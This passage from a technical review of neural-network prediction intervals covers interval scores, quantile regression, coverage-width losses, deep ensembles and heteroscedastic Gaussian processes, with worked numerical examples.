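IS = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval).

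For a 95% target, 2/α is 40. If the interval runs from 2 to 6 and the observation is 7, the score is 4 + 40 × 1 = 44.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, obtain this score as a special case of adding two quantile losses, and a short calculation confirms it. When y is inside the interval, the pinball losses are (α/2)(y − L) for the lower bound and (α/2)(U − y) for the upper one. They add up to (α/2)(U − L), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. When y is below L, the sum is

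(1 − α/2)(L − y) + (α/2)(U − y) = (L − y) + (α/2)(U − L).

Multiplying the sum by 2/α gives the width plus 2/α times the miss distance. The same holds when the observation is above U. In the numerical example, the pinball losses are 0.125 and 0.975, and 40 times their sum is again 44. Training on the interval score is therefore the same as training on the sum of the two pinball losses, apart from a constant factor that a change in learning rate can offset.

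Brehmer and Gneiting also show that, among standard losses for the equal-tailed interval, the interval score is essentially the only one that treats misses above and below alike and does not change when the interval and the observation shift by the same amount.

The score penalises width, yet it does not sacrifice coverage where noise is high. For normal noise with standard deviation σ and an interval reaching z standard deviations either side of the mean, the expected score is

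2σ × [z + (2/α)(φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z)))],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The noise level σ only multiplies the bracket, so the best z is the same at every input. Setting the bracket's slope to zero gives 1 − Φ(z) = α/2, or z = 1.96 for a 95% target. Misses are typically further from the interval where the noise is larger, so their cost grows in step with the cost of width.

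### Learning every quantile, and bounds that cross

Separately trained quantile estimates can cross, so that the 2.5% estimate is above the 97.5% one at some inputs. Grillo and colleagues occasionally saw this when they trained separate networks to forecast sales of 15 food products and the revenue of 10 shops. Training one network to output the median and both bounds avoided the problem. The joint network's coverage was equal to the target or slightly below it, whereas separate networks of the same size had almost perfect coverage.

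In Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's simultaneous quantile regression (SQR), one network learns all the quantiles by taking the level q as an extra input. During training, each example gets a fresh level drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the network minimises the pinball loss at that level. Evaluating the network at q = 0.025 and q = 0.975 gives a 95% interval. In a test with ten inputs and normal noise, joint training greatly reduced quantile crossing. Crossing can still occur because the loss does not force the output to rise with q.

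A user of SQR can also take a different pair, such as the 1% and 96% quantiles, if that interval is narrower. In *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024) argue that this flexibility has a drawback, because estimating infinitely many quantiles is harder than estimating two. In their tests on 12 datasets with a 90% target, a network trained on just two quantiles came within 2.5 percentage points of the target coverage on all 12, SQR with the central pair on 9, and SQR with the narrowest pair on 5. Picking the narrowest pair tends to select intervals whose width the network has underestimated. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz had reported better results for the central pair, with average test coverage between 92% and 95% on eight datasets for a 95% target, though they kept only models that had come close to the target on validation data.

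The outputs can be designed so that the interval's bounds cannot cross. QpiGNN, for example, predicts a centre and a positive half-width. Pouplin and colleagues use a loss that doesn't distinguish between the two outputs, and take the smaller one as the lower bound.

### The narrowest intervals with 95% marginal coverage

Coverage-width losses aim at a different interval. To see which, suppose the distribution of y at each input is known, and choose L(x) and U(x) to minimise mean width subject to marginal coverage of 1 − α. With a Lagrange multiplier η for the coverage constraint, the quantity to minimise is the average over x of

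U − L − η × [F(U | x) − F(L | x)].

The multiplier is the only link between different inputs, so once η is fixed, the minimisation can treat each x separately. The slope with respect to U is 1 − ηp(U | x), where p is the probability density of y at x. The slope with respect to L is −1 + ηp(L | x). Setting both to zero gives

p(L | x) = p(U | x) = 1/η at every x.

The density at the ends of the interval must therefore be the same for all inputs. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2022), in *Prediction intervals with controlled length in the heteroscedastic Gaussian regression*, derived the equivalent rule of including every value of y whose density exceeds a single threshold. They started from the opposite problem, minimising misses for a fixed mean width, because a very wide interval may be useless in practice.

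The ideal interval breaks this rule whenever the noise varies. In the running example, the density at its ends is about 1.17 at x = 0.5 and 0.073 at x = 2, so a little extra width adds about 16 times as much coverage at x = 0.5 as at x = 2. Narrowing the interval at x = 2 and widening it slightly at x = 0.5 can therefore reduce the mean width without changing marginal coverage.

For normal noise the rule has an explicit solution. The density at z standard deviations from the mean is φ(z)/σ(x), and setting this equal to 1/η gives a half-width of z(x)σ(x), with

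z(x) = √(2 ln(K/σ(x))), where K = η/√(2π).

Coverage is lower where the noise is larger, because z(x) is smaller there. Where σ(x) exceeds K, the density never reaches the threshold, so the best interval has zero width.

In the running example, σ(x) = 0.2x² and x is uniform between −2 and 2. Solving numerically for 95% marginal coverage gives K of about 2.01. Since σ(x) never exceeds 0.8, no interval disappears, but coverage varies considerably with x.

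| x | Noise standard deviation | z(x) | Ideal width | Width that minimises the mean | Conditional coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.05 | 2.72 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 99.3% |
| ±1 | 0.20 | 2.15 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 96.8% |
| ±1.5 | 0.45 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 1.56 | 91.6% |
| ±2 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 3.14 | 2.17 | 82.5% |

The minimum-width interval has a mean width of 0.93, about 11% narrower than the ideal interval's 1.05. It is wider than the ideal interval for inputs within about 1.2 of zero and narrower beyond that. The noisiest quarter of the inputs, those more than 1.5 from zero, accounts for about 63% of its misses, compared with 25% for the ideal interval.

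If the noise has the same variance everywhere, z(x) is constant and the two intervals coincide. The objectives conflict only when the noise distribution changes with the input.

The QD loss counts width only on captured examples, which changes the calculation slightly. An interval with conditional coverage C(z) = 2Φ(z) − 1 now contributes its width only that share of the time. The quantity to minimise becomes the average of C(z) × 2zσ, again with marginal coverage fixed, and the condition at each input is

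z + C(z)/(2φ(z)) = η/(2σ(x)).

The left-hand side rises with z, so noisier inputs still get a smaller z. Solving the condition for the running example gives coverage of about 82% at x = ±2 and 97% at x = ±1, with the mean width still about 0.93. Counting only captured widths therefore makes the imbalance very slightly worse, but it prevents the extreme case, because the condition always has a solution with z above zero.

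These figures describe the optimum of the objective with unlimited data and a flexible network, which a trained network may not reach. As shown earlier, the QD penalty also pushes overall coverage above the target, but the objective still favours concentrating misses where the noise is high.

### What a narrower interval shows

Suppose two methods both reach 95% marginal coverage on a test set and one has intervals 11% narrower on average. In the running example, the narrower method could be the one with 82.5% coverage at x = ±2, and the wider one could have exactly 95% coverage at every input. The narrower method is the better choice for a user who cares only about average width and the total number of misses.

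Coverage and mean width alone cannot show whether the method's intervals are closer to the ideal ones. A method can save width by following the noise more accurately, as the ideal interval does compared with the constant band, or by shifting misses to noisy inputs. The interval score can distinguish the two in this example, because it averages 1.25 for the ideal interval and 1.36 for the minimum-width one. Pouplin and colleagues acknowledge that near-optimal conditional coverage generally requires wider intervals than marginal coverage does.

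### Skewed noise and the case for choosing the interval directly

A quantile pair that leaves 2.5% in each tail gives the narrowest 95% interval when the noise is symmetric with a single peak, but *Uncertainty Quantification in SVM prediction* (Anand, 2025) points out that this does not hold for asymmetric noise. For example, exponential noise with mean 1 is densest at zero and has a long upper tail. Its equal-tailed 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 3.69, which is 22% wider than the interval from 0 to 3.00 with the same coverage. Using the narrower interval does not reduce conditional coverage, unlike narrowing intervals by moving misses between inputs.

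Pouplin and colleagues therefore argue for learning the interval without fixing its quantile levels first. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that, in practically relevant settings, no loss computed from one interval and one observation at a time is minimised at each input by the shortest interval with 95% coverage. Methods that seek narrower intervals under skewed noise thus need something more, such as a tuned setting or an estimate of the whole distribution.

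The loss that Pouplin and colleagues propose, relaxed quantile regression (RQR), multiplies the distances from the observation to the two bounds. With κ = (y − L)(y − U), which is negative when y is inside the interval, the loss is

(1 − α)κ if κ ≥ 0, and −ακ if κ < 0.

Setting this loss's slopes to zero requires that, at each input, coverage equal 1 − α and the mean of the captured observations equal the mean of all observations. The second condition suits symmetric noise but works badly when the noise is skewed. In the exponential example, the resulting interval is about 4.7 wide, even wider than the equal-tailed one.

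RQR therefore needs a width penalty, and Pouplin and colleagues add λ/2 times the squared width. On artificial data with skewed noise and an 80% target, the mean width was 1.61 for the quantile pair, 1.72 for RQR without the penalty and 1.50 with it. The penalty lowers coverage by 2λ at every input, whatever the noise level, so they raise the coverage level in the loss by the same amount. Penalising width moves misses to noisy inputs when the loss measures coverage only as an average over many inputs, but does not do so by itself.

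RQR's other drawback is sensitivity to outliers, because the product of two distances grows roughly with the square of the error. Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024), in *Tube Loss*, propose a loss that grows only linearly. It divides the interval at the height rU + (1 − r)L, where r is a setting between 0 and 1:

| Position of y | Tube loss |
|---|---|
| Above U | (1 − α)(y − U) |
| Inside, at or above the dividing line | α(U − y) |
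| Inside, below the dividing line | α(y − L) |
| Below L | (1 − α)(L − y) |

Anand and colleagues prove that, as the training set grows, the share of observations above the dividing line that lie above U approaches α, as does the share of those below the line that lie below L. Marginal coverage therefore approaches 1 − α for any r. They note that this does not guarantee coverage at each input. But as with pinball loss, a network flexible enough to minimize the loss at every input would meet the same conditions at each one.

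The setting r moves the interval up or down. A smaller r lowers the dividing line, so more of the allowed misses fall above the interval and the interval shifts down, which suits noise with a long upper tail. When r differs from 0.5, the loss jumps at the dividing line, and the proof does not fully account for the jump. The jump does not affect gradient descent, for the same reason that gradient descent cannot minimise a hard count. The coverage result therefore describes the point where gradient descent converges, while the exact minimum of the loss has coverage below the target. Anand and colleagues report that the jump caused no problems in their experiments.

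They tested r with an 80% coverage target on data whose noise followed a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, shifted to have mean zero. Lowering r from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced mean width by about 22%, from 6.47 to roughly 5.1, with little change in coverage. This overstates the reduction relative to an equal-tailed interval, because r = 0.5 does not give equal tails under skewed noise. It places the dividing line midway between the bounds, above the median, so fewer misses fall above the interval than below. The true equal-tailed interval for this noise is 5.67 wide, which makes the reduction closer to 11%. The shortest interval is about 4.6 wide.

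Their comparison with pinball loss on the same kind of data has a similar flaw. For a 60% target, the Tube loss gave a mean width of 3.17 at its better setting, and the best of three quantile pairs, the equal-tailed one, gave 3.62. The other two pairs shifted the interval up into the long tail. A pair shifted the other way, such as the 5% and 65% quantiles, has a true width of 2.93. The experiment shows the benefit of moving the interval towards the dense part of the distribution, which a suitable quantile pair can also do.

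A second setting, δ, adds δ times the width to the loss. Anand and colleagues use it when coverage on validation data is above the target. When gradient descent converges, this term has lowered coverage by 2δ at every input, so, like RQR's penalty, it does not concentrate misses at noisy inputs. On a dataset of 167 servo motor measurements, they raised δ until validation coverage fell from 82% to the 80% target, and mean width on the test set fell by about 44%. With normal noise, that change in coverage would narrow the intervals by only about 4%. Most of the reduction must have had another cause, perhaps a poor fit at δ = 0, and the test set had only about 17 cases.

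Both r and a fixed quantile pair apply the same adjustment to all inputs. If the noise is skewed upwards at some inputs and downwards at others, neither gives the shortest interval everywhere. SQR allows a different quantile pair at each input, but this risks the undercoverage that Pouplin and colleagues found.

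## Ensembles of networks

The losses described so far train one network to estimate how widely observations scatter. They do not account for errors in the fitted bounds, which tend to be largest where training data are scarce. The usual remedy is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. In the best-known version, the deep ensemble, each network predicts a mean and a variance instead of two bounds. Networks of this kind also have training problems.

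### Predicting a mean and a variance

Nix and Weigend's network has one output for the mean, μ(x), and one for the variance, σ²(x). A function such as ln(1 + eᶻ) keeps the variance positive. Training treats each observation as a draw from a normal distribution with the predicted mean and variance, and minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the observed values have a higher predicted density. Leaving out a constant, the NLL for one example is

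NLL = ½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

The first term penalises large variances. The second penalises errors, but less heavily where the predicted variance is large. The 95% prediction interval is μ(x) ± 1.96σ(x).

For a single observation, the slope of the loss with respect to σ² is

(σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴),

which is zero when the variance equals the squared error. Over many observations at the same input, the best variance is the average squared error, which is the noise variance plus (f(x) − μ(x))². A network that has learned the mean correctly therefore outputs the noise variance. If the mean is wrong, the variance output grows to cover the misfit as well.

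Non-normal noise does not change this result, but it makes the factor of 1.96 unreliable. For exponential noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96. Its coverage is 94.8%, close to the 95% target, but about a quarter of its width lies below zero, where no observation can fall. It is 31% wider than the shortest interval with 95% coverage.

### How a large variance stops the mean from learning

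Only the second term of the NLL contains μ. Differentiating it gives the slope for the mean:

∂NLL/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ².

The slope of half the squared error with respect to μ is μ − y. The NLL divides this slope by the predicted variance, which reduces the influence of high-variance examples on the mean. This is sensible when the variance reflects real noise. In the running example, the noise variance at x = 2 is 256 times that at x = 0.5, so an observation at x = 2 contains correspondingly less information about the curve.

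Early in training, however, much of the predicted variance reflects the poor fit of the mean. Once the variance has grown to match the squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the mean has magnitude |y − μ| / (y − μ)², or 1/|y − μ|, so training corrects the mean less where its error is larger.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that training with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) can produce a poor fit even on an easy problem. They trained a network on the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates under squared error, but under the NLL it still had not fitted part of the curve after 10 million.

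The network first found roughly the best straight line, and its variance output rose to match the remaining errors. Errors above and below the line balanced, so the mean stopped changing. When the network later began to fit one part of the curve, the variance there fell, which gave the examples there more influence and those elsewhere less. Seitzer and colleagues describe this effect as a change in how often training samples each example. For the badly fitted region, the effective sampling probability fell from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵.

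A flat line through the wave has an average squared error of 0.08, 800 times the noise variance of 0.0001. Where the network outputs such a line, its 95% interval has a half-width of about 0.55, compared with an ideal half-width of 0.02. The interval contains practically every observation, so a test for undercoverage alone would not detect the failure.

### Changing the weights on the errors

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ²ᵝ and holds that factor fixed when computing slopes. The slope for the mean becomes

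(μ − y) / σ²⁽¹⁻ᵝ⁾.

With β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL, and with β = 1 it has the same slope as squared error. They recommend β = 0.5, which divides each error by the standard deviation instead of the variance. In a simulated task of predicting how an object slides, this reduced the root mean squared error from 0.019 to 0.006. The ordinary NLL had handled many of the difficult cases by assigning them a high variance, and those were the important ones, in which objects interacted.

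β-NLL adds a setting to choose, and the value of its loss no longer shows how good the model is. It also does not fully restore the accuracy of the mean. On 12 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection, plain squared error was the most accurate method or statistically tied with it every time. β-NLL with β = 0.5 managed this on seven datasets and the ordinary NLL on five. Raising β to 1 gave more accurate means but worse likelihoods than β = 0.5.

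Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, went further and made the mean independent of the variance. Their method trains the mean with the slope μ − y and prevents the variance output from changing any layers that the two outputs share, because variance errors could otherwise still alter the mean through those layers. With both changes, the mean goes through exactly the same updates as it would in a network with no variance output.

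On 11 UCI datasets, Stirn and colleagues compared each method with a network that predicted only the mean. For yacht resistance, the root mean squared error was 0.023 standard deviations of the target for the mean-only network and 0.657 for the network trained with ordinary NLL. Their own method matched the mean-only network on every dataset, as they had proved it would.

That guarantee also means that the method's mean can never be more accurate than a mean-only network's. The method loses the benefit of giving more weight to low-noise observations. On one set of measurements of how strongly CRISPR guides suppress genes, β-NLL had a slightly lower error than the mean-only network, 0.272 against 0.279. The variance output also has to use features that the shared layers learned for the mean. On the small Boston housing dataset, the method's average log-likelihood was −17.4, compared with −2.0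 for the ordinary NLL, which suggests that it predicted far too little variance for some houses.

A more recent method reverses the NLL's weighting. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, study imbalanced regression, where some target values are rare in the training data. They prove that when the predicted variance matches the squared error, the NLL's slope for the mean approaches zero as the error grows. Rare cases usually have large errors, so they receive the weakest corrections. In their method, DUO, the mean minimises squared error with a weight of

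1 + w(y)σ(x),

where w(y) is larger for rarer target values. A separate loss trains the variance while holding the mean fixed, and a third term arranges the network's internal features.

On photographs labelled with age, DUO reduced the average error for rare ages to 9.9 years, from 13.4 with squared error. Without DUO's feature term, the error was 10.8 years, so most of the gain came from the losses for the mean and variance. The average error for common ages rose slightly, from 6.7 to 7.0 years.

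Weighting can also misplace prediction intervals. A weight that depends only on x leaves the best prediction at the true mean, but one that depends on y shifts it towards rare values. Suppose that at some input y is 30 with probability 0.9 and 70 with probability 0.1. The mean is 34, but if the rarer value has three times the weight, the best prediction becomes 40, and an interval centred there is too high. Zhou and colleagues focus on errors in point predictions, so their main results do not show how this affects coverage.

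The table compares the slopes for the mean at two examples, one with a small error and one with a large error. In both, the predicted standard deviation matches the error.

| Loss | Size of slope: error 0.1, σ = 0.1 | Size of slope: error 1, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLL | 10 | 1 |
| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error | 0.1 | 1 |
| DUO with w(y) = 1 | 0.11 | 2 |

### Overfitting the mean or the noise

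A very flexible network can also make the opposite error and predict too little variance. If its mean passes exactly through one training observation, the NLL for that example is ½ ln σ², which falls without limit as the variance approaches zero. The loss then has no minimum, and the network can predict almost no variance around a value it has merely memorised.

Penalties on large weights prevent this, but they are hard to balance. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trained separate networks for the mean and the noise under many combinations of penalties. They found five kinds of outcome. When the penalties dominated, both outputs stayed flat. When only the mean was strongly penalized, it stayed flat and the noise output accounted for the whole pattern. When the penalty on the mean was too weak, the mean ran through the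 training points and the predicted noise vanished. In the fourth outcome, the mean was smooth, but the noise output matched each training error individually. Only in the fifth did both networks fit reasonably well.

The changes between some of these regions were abrupt, so a slightly different penalty could turn a fitted mean that memorised the data into a flat one. Wong-Toi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a mathematical model that contains no neural network, which suggests that the pattern does not come from a particular architecture.

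As a remedy, they propose a simpler search over two settings. The first, ρ, controls the weight of the likelihood relative to the penalties, and the second, γ, controls how much of the penalty falls on the mean. The search covers only combinations with ρ = 1 − γ, a line that should cross the region of good settings. With 20 candidate values for each setting, this means training 20 models instead of 400.

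The search still requires a lot of training, and its result accounts only for noise. The comparison with β-NLL is also hard to interpret. On standardised concrete-strength data, the search had a mean squared error of 0.11 and β-NLL had 15.0. Always predicting the average would give about 1, so β-NLL must have failed outright in some runs. On the housing data, the search had an error of 1.22, no better than one would expect from predicting the average price.

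### Combining networks into a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the deep ensemble in 2017. It is a set of mean-and-variance networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Pearce and colleagues describe it as a modern form of Heskes' 1996 method without bootstrap resampling.

The ensemble's predictive distribution is an equal mixture of its members' normal distributions. Drawing from it amounts to choosing a member at random and then drawing y from that member's distribution. With M members, the mean of the mixture is

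μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ,

and the law of total variance gives its variance:

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)².

The first term estimates the noise, and the second, the spread of the means, estimates model uncertainty.

Suppose five members predict means of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 at some input, each with a variance of 0.04. A single member's 95% interval has a half-width of 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.39. The ensemble mean is 1.0, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.10, so the spread term is 0.10/5 = 0.02. Adding this to the members' variance of 0.04 gives a total variance of 0.06 and a half-width of 1.96 × √0.06, or about 0.48. A mixture of normals is not normal, but the normal approximation is close here, since the interval from 0.52 to 1.48 contains 95.2% of the mixture.

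An ensemble of networks trained with squared error and no variance output has only the spread term. Each member estimates f(x), so the spread of their predictions gives some indication of the error in the mean but does not measure the noise in the next observation. In the running example, suppose the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05 at x = 2, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8. An interval of ±1.96 × 0.05 around the correct mean would contain only about 10% of new observations. More data would lower this coverage further, because the predictions would move closer together while the noise stayed the same.

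A variance output supplies the missing term, but averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all the members share, and the variance formula counts that mistake as noise. Stirn and colleagues placed two isolated training points, one on each side of the rest of their data, and found that an ensemble trained with the ordinary NLL misfit one of them and predicted a high variance there, as a single network had. On the yacht data, the ensemble's root mean squared error was 0.663, compared with 0.657 for one network. Training every member with Stirn and colleagues' method reduced the ensemble's error to 0.024.

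### What the spread measures

The spread of the members' means shows how much the prediction depends on the random start. This is only part of model uncertainty, because another training sample might have moved all the members in the same direction. Bootstrap resampling captures some of that variation, but each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples. Pearce and colleagues got worse results with resampling than with random starts alone. They suspected that resampling would need a much larger ensemble, and they note that nobody has given a robust justification for the advantage of random starts.

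Five networks also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their means at an input behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the sample variance will fall between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true variance 95% of the time. This imprecision matters most where noise is low and the spread accounts for most of the interval's width.

Where there are no data, the loss does not directly constrain the predictions. The members' predictions there depend on their architecture, their starting weights and what they learned from data elsewhere. Different starting weights may lead to different predictions, but networks with the same architecture and training data can still extrapolate in the same way. The ensemble's estimate of model uncertainty is then small, even for an input unlike any in the training data.

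In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey centred on classification, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rate deep ensembles as the "gold standard" for uncertainty estimates, but also place them among the methods that need the most computation. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to use.

### Ensembles of interval networks

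A single interval network has no spread term either, so nothing warns of an extrapolation like the upper bound of 1.8 at x = 2 from the toy network, which had training data only at x = 1. Pearce and colleagues therefore combine the bounds of several interval networks, a method they call QD-Ens. At each input, it averages the members' upper bounds and adds 1.96 times their standard deviation:

U* = mean(Uₘ) + 1.96 × sd(Uₘ).

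The lower bound is the average of the members' lower bounds minus 1.96 times their standard deviation.

An ensemble helps only if its members extrapolate differently. Copies of the toy network would all extrapolate the same way, because each bound is a weight times x, so members that agree at x = 1 also agree at x = 2. Larger networks can differ more, and in one test by Pearce and colleagues, the spread among members grew in a gap between two groups of training points.

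The formula also combines noise and model uncertainty in an unusual way, by adding their half-widths. Suppose the five members from the earlier example output their intervals directly, each with a half-width of 0.39. Their upper bounds run from 1.19 to 1.59, with an average of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.158. (Like Pearce and colleagues, this divides the sum of squared deviations by four instead of five.) The formula adds 1.96 × 0.158, or 0.31, to the average, so the final upper bound is 1.70 and the half-width is 0.70.

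QD-Ens added a half-width of 0.39 for noise to one of 0.31 for disagreement, giving 0.70. Independent errors partly cancel, so their variances add but their standard deviations do not. Combining the variances gave a half-width of 0.48, or 0.50 with the same division by four that QD-Ens uses. The QD-Ens interval contains 99.7% of the mixture instead of 95%. Adding half-widths makes the interval at most 41% wider than combining variances, and this maximum occurs when the noise and the disagreement are equally large.

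If the members' bounds vary normally around the right value, adding the half-widths gives a cautious upper limit for the 97.5% quantile itself. A prediction interval doesn't need this, because it only has to contain the next observation.

The intervals that Pearce and colleagues actually computed were narrower. In *Prediction Intervals*, Salem, Langseth and Ramampiaro (2020) found that the published code divides the standard deviation by √M, which gives the standard error of the average bound. In the example, this reduces the margin from 0.31 to 0.14 and the half-width to 0.53. That is close to 0.50, but the standard error shrinks as the ensemble grows. With 100 members that disagreed just as much, the half-width would be only 0.42, and most of the allowance for model uncertainty would be lost.

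Salem and colleagues argue that both versions produce too much coverage if the true distribution is normal and each member's interval is off-centre but still has the right coverage. An off-centre interval has to be wider than a centred one to contain the same share of observations. Averaging the bounds can cancel the shifts, but it keeps the extra width, and the added margin widens the interval further. But trained members do not necessarily have the right coverage. In Salem and colleagues' benchmark runs, individual QD networks with two hidden layers averaged only 88% to 94% coverage, so a generous margin partly made up for intervals that were too narrow.

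### The split-normal mixture

Salem and colleagues propose turning each member's interval into a full distribution before combining them. Their networks output a point prediction ŷ as well as the two bounds. For each member, they join two halves of normal distributions at ŷ, with standard deviation σ₁ below it and σ₂ above it. This split normal can be wider on one side than on the other. The starting values are

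σ₁ = (ŷ − L)/1.96 and σ₂ = (U − ŷ)/1.96,

and gradient descent then adjusts them until 2.5% of the distribution lies below L and 2.5% above U. Averaging the members' densities gives a mixture, and its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the final bounds.

In the five-member example, each split normal is an ordinary normal distribution, and the mixture's quantiles give a half-width of about 0.48, which agrees with the law of total variance. The method doesn't need the mixture to be nearly normal, so it can also handle members that form separate clusters, where a normal approximation may fit badly.

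The new point prediction comes with changes to the loss, which adds squared error for ŷ and a penalty whenever ŷ lies outside the bounds:

max(0, L − ŷ) + max(0, ŷ − U).

If the bounds cross, this penalty is at least as large as the distance between them, and its slope pushes them back towards the right order. The QD loss provides almost no such push. The difference matters for ensembles because every member has to train successfully. On the protein data, Salem and colleagues had to restart training 22 times to get 25 usable QD networks, while their own loss needed no restarts on any dataset.

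They also compared the two ways of combining intervals on the same trained networks. On all ten benchmark datasets, the standard-error version of QD-Ens gave intervals 6% to 15% wider than the mixture's. Its coverage was at least 95% on every dataset, while the mixture's was 94% on four. The mixture thus removed some unnecessary width but fell slightly short on coverage.

The method treats L and U as the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, but the coverage-width loss does not train them to be those quantiles. With exponential noise, for example, the shortest 95% interval has no probability below it and 5% above it. The method also places the peak of the fitted distribution at ŷ, but squared error trains ŷ to be the mean, which differs from the peak when noise is skewed.

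Even when the noise is normal, the standard deviation inferred from an interval can be wrong if the noise variance changes with the input. In the running example, the intervals with the smallest mean width have a half-width of about 1.09 at x = 2 and contain only 82.5% of observations there. Treating the interval at x = 2 as a 95% interval gives a noise standard deviation of 0.56 instead of the true 0.80. If every ensemble member has learned the same narrow interval, the mixture will reproduce it.

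## Gaussian processes with constant and with varying noise

A Gaussian process computes model uncertainty from a formula, given an assumption about how smoothly the unknown function varies, whereas an ensemble estimates it from the disagreement among several networks. The standard Gaussian process gives wide intervals far from the training data, but it assumes constant noise, so it cannot widen intervals where the observations scatter more. Versions with varying noise can widen intervals in both cases, although the noise is hard to estimate.

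### The kernel and the prediction formulas

A Gaussian process treats the values of f at different inputs as random variables. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, define it by the requirement that any finite number of these variables have a joint normal distribution. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

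k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

The signal variance s² sets how far the function typically departs from its prior mean, which is usually zero. The length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function can change noticeably. With ℓ = 1, function values have a correlation of 0.995 at inputs 0.1 apart and 0.011 at inputs 3 apart.

Suppose there are n observations, collected in a vector y, with noise variance σ². Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k* the vector of kernel values between a new input and each training input. The prediction for a new observation is then normal, with

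mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = s² + σ² − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*.

The variance is s² + σ² before any data, and the last term subtracts the amount by which the training inputs reduce uncertainty about f at the new input. Subtracting σ² from the result gives the model variance.

For example, suppose s² = 1, ℓ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, with two observations, y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1.

| New input x | Predicted mean | Model variance | Half-width of 95% interval |
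|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.06 |

Away from the data, the mean returns to zero and the variance to 1.1, the values from before the data.

The observed values y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the second observation had been 100 instead of 1, every half-width in the table would be the same. Scatter affects the intervals only through the fitted values of s², ℓ and σ², which apply to the whole input range. The usual way to fit them is to maximise the log marginal likelihood,

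log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ ln|K + σ²I| − (n/2) ln 2π.

The first term measures how well the settings fit the data. The second penalises settings that spread probability over too many possible datasets.

### Constant noise in the running example

In the running example, the noise variance is 0.04x⁴, with x uniform between −2 and 2. Suppose a Gaussian process has learned the curve 0.3 sin(x) correctly and has enough data for the model variance to be negligible. The best single noise variance is then the average squared error, which is 0.04 × 3.2 = 0.128 because x⁴ averages 3.2 over this range. The standard deviation is 0.358, so the 95% interval has a half-width of 0.70 at every input.

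| x | Noise standard deviation | Ideal half-width | Constant-noise half-width | Conditional coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | almost 100% |
| ±1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.70 | above 99.9% |
| ±1.5 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 88% |
| ±2 | 0.80 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 62% |

Marginal coverage is about 93%, slightly below the target because the errors pooled across inputs have longer tails than a normal distribution. The mean width is 1.40, a third more than the ideal interval's 1.05. The average interval score is about 2.29, compared with 1.25 for the ideal interval.

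Fitted models can also reach the target coverage without capturing how the noise varies. In *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets*, Potter, Moran and colleagues (2026) simulated noisy surfaces over two inputs. On a 50 × 50 grid with their roughest type of surface, the intervals of a constant-noise Gaussian process contained 95.2% of observations, but the correlation between its predicted standard deviation and the true one was 0.01.

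### A second process for the noise

Varying noise requires only a small change to the prediction formulas. If r(x) is the noise variance at x, a diagonal matrix with entries r(x₁), …, r(xₙ) replaces σ²I, and r at the new input replaces the separate σ². In the two-point example, if the noise variance is 0.01 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, the half-widths at those inputs become 0.28 and 2.31. The predicted mean at x = 1 falls from 0.87 to 0.39 because the noisy observation there now has less weight.

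The noise variance r(x) is unknown, so Goldberg, Williams and Bishop (1998), in *Regression with Input-dependent Noise*, modelled its logarithm with a second Gaussian process, which keeps the variance positive and makes it change smoothly. Their method alternates between drawing a plausible curve f given the noise levels and drawing plausible noise levels given the curve. Averaging predictions over many draws accounts for uncertainty about both the noise and f. On 60 points from a sine wave whose noise standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 1.5, the estimated noise followed the true increase closely.

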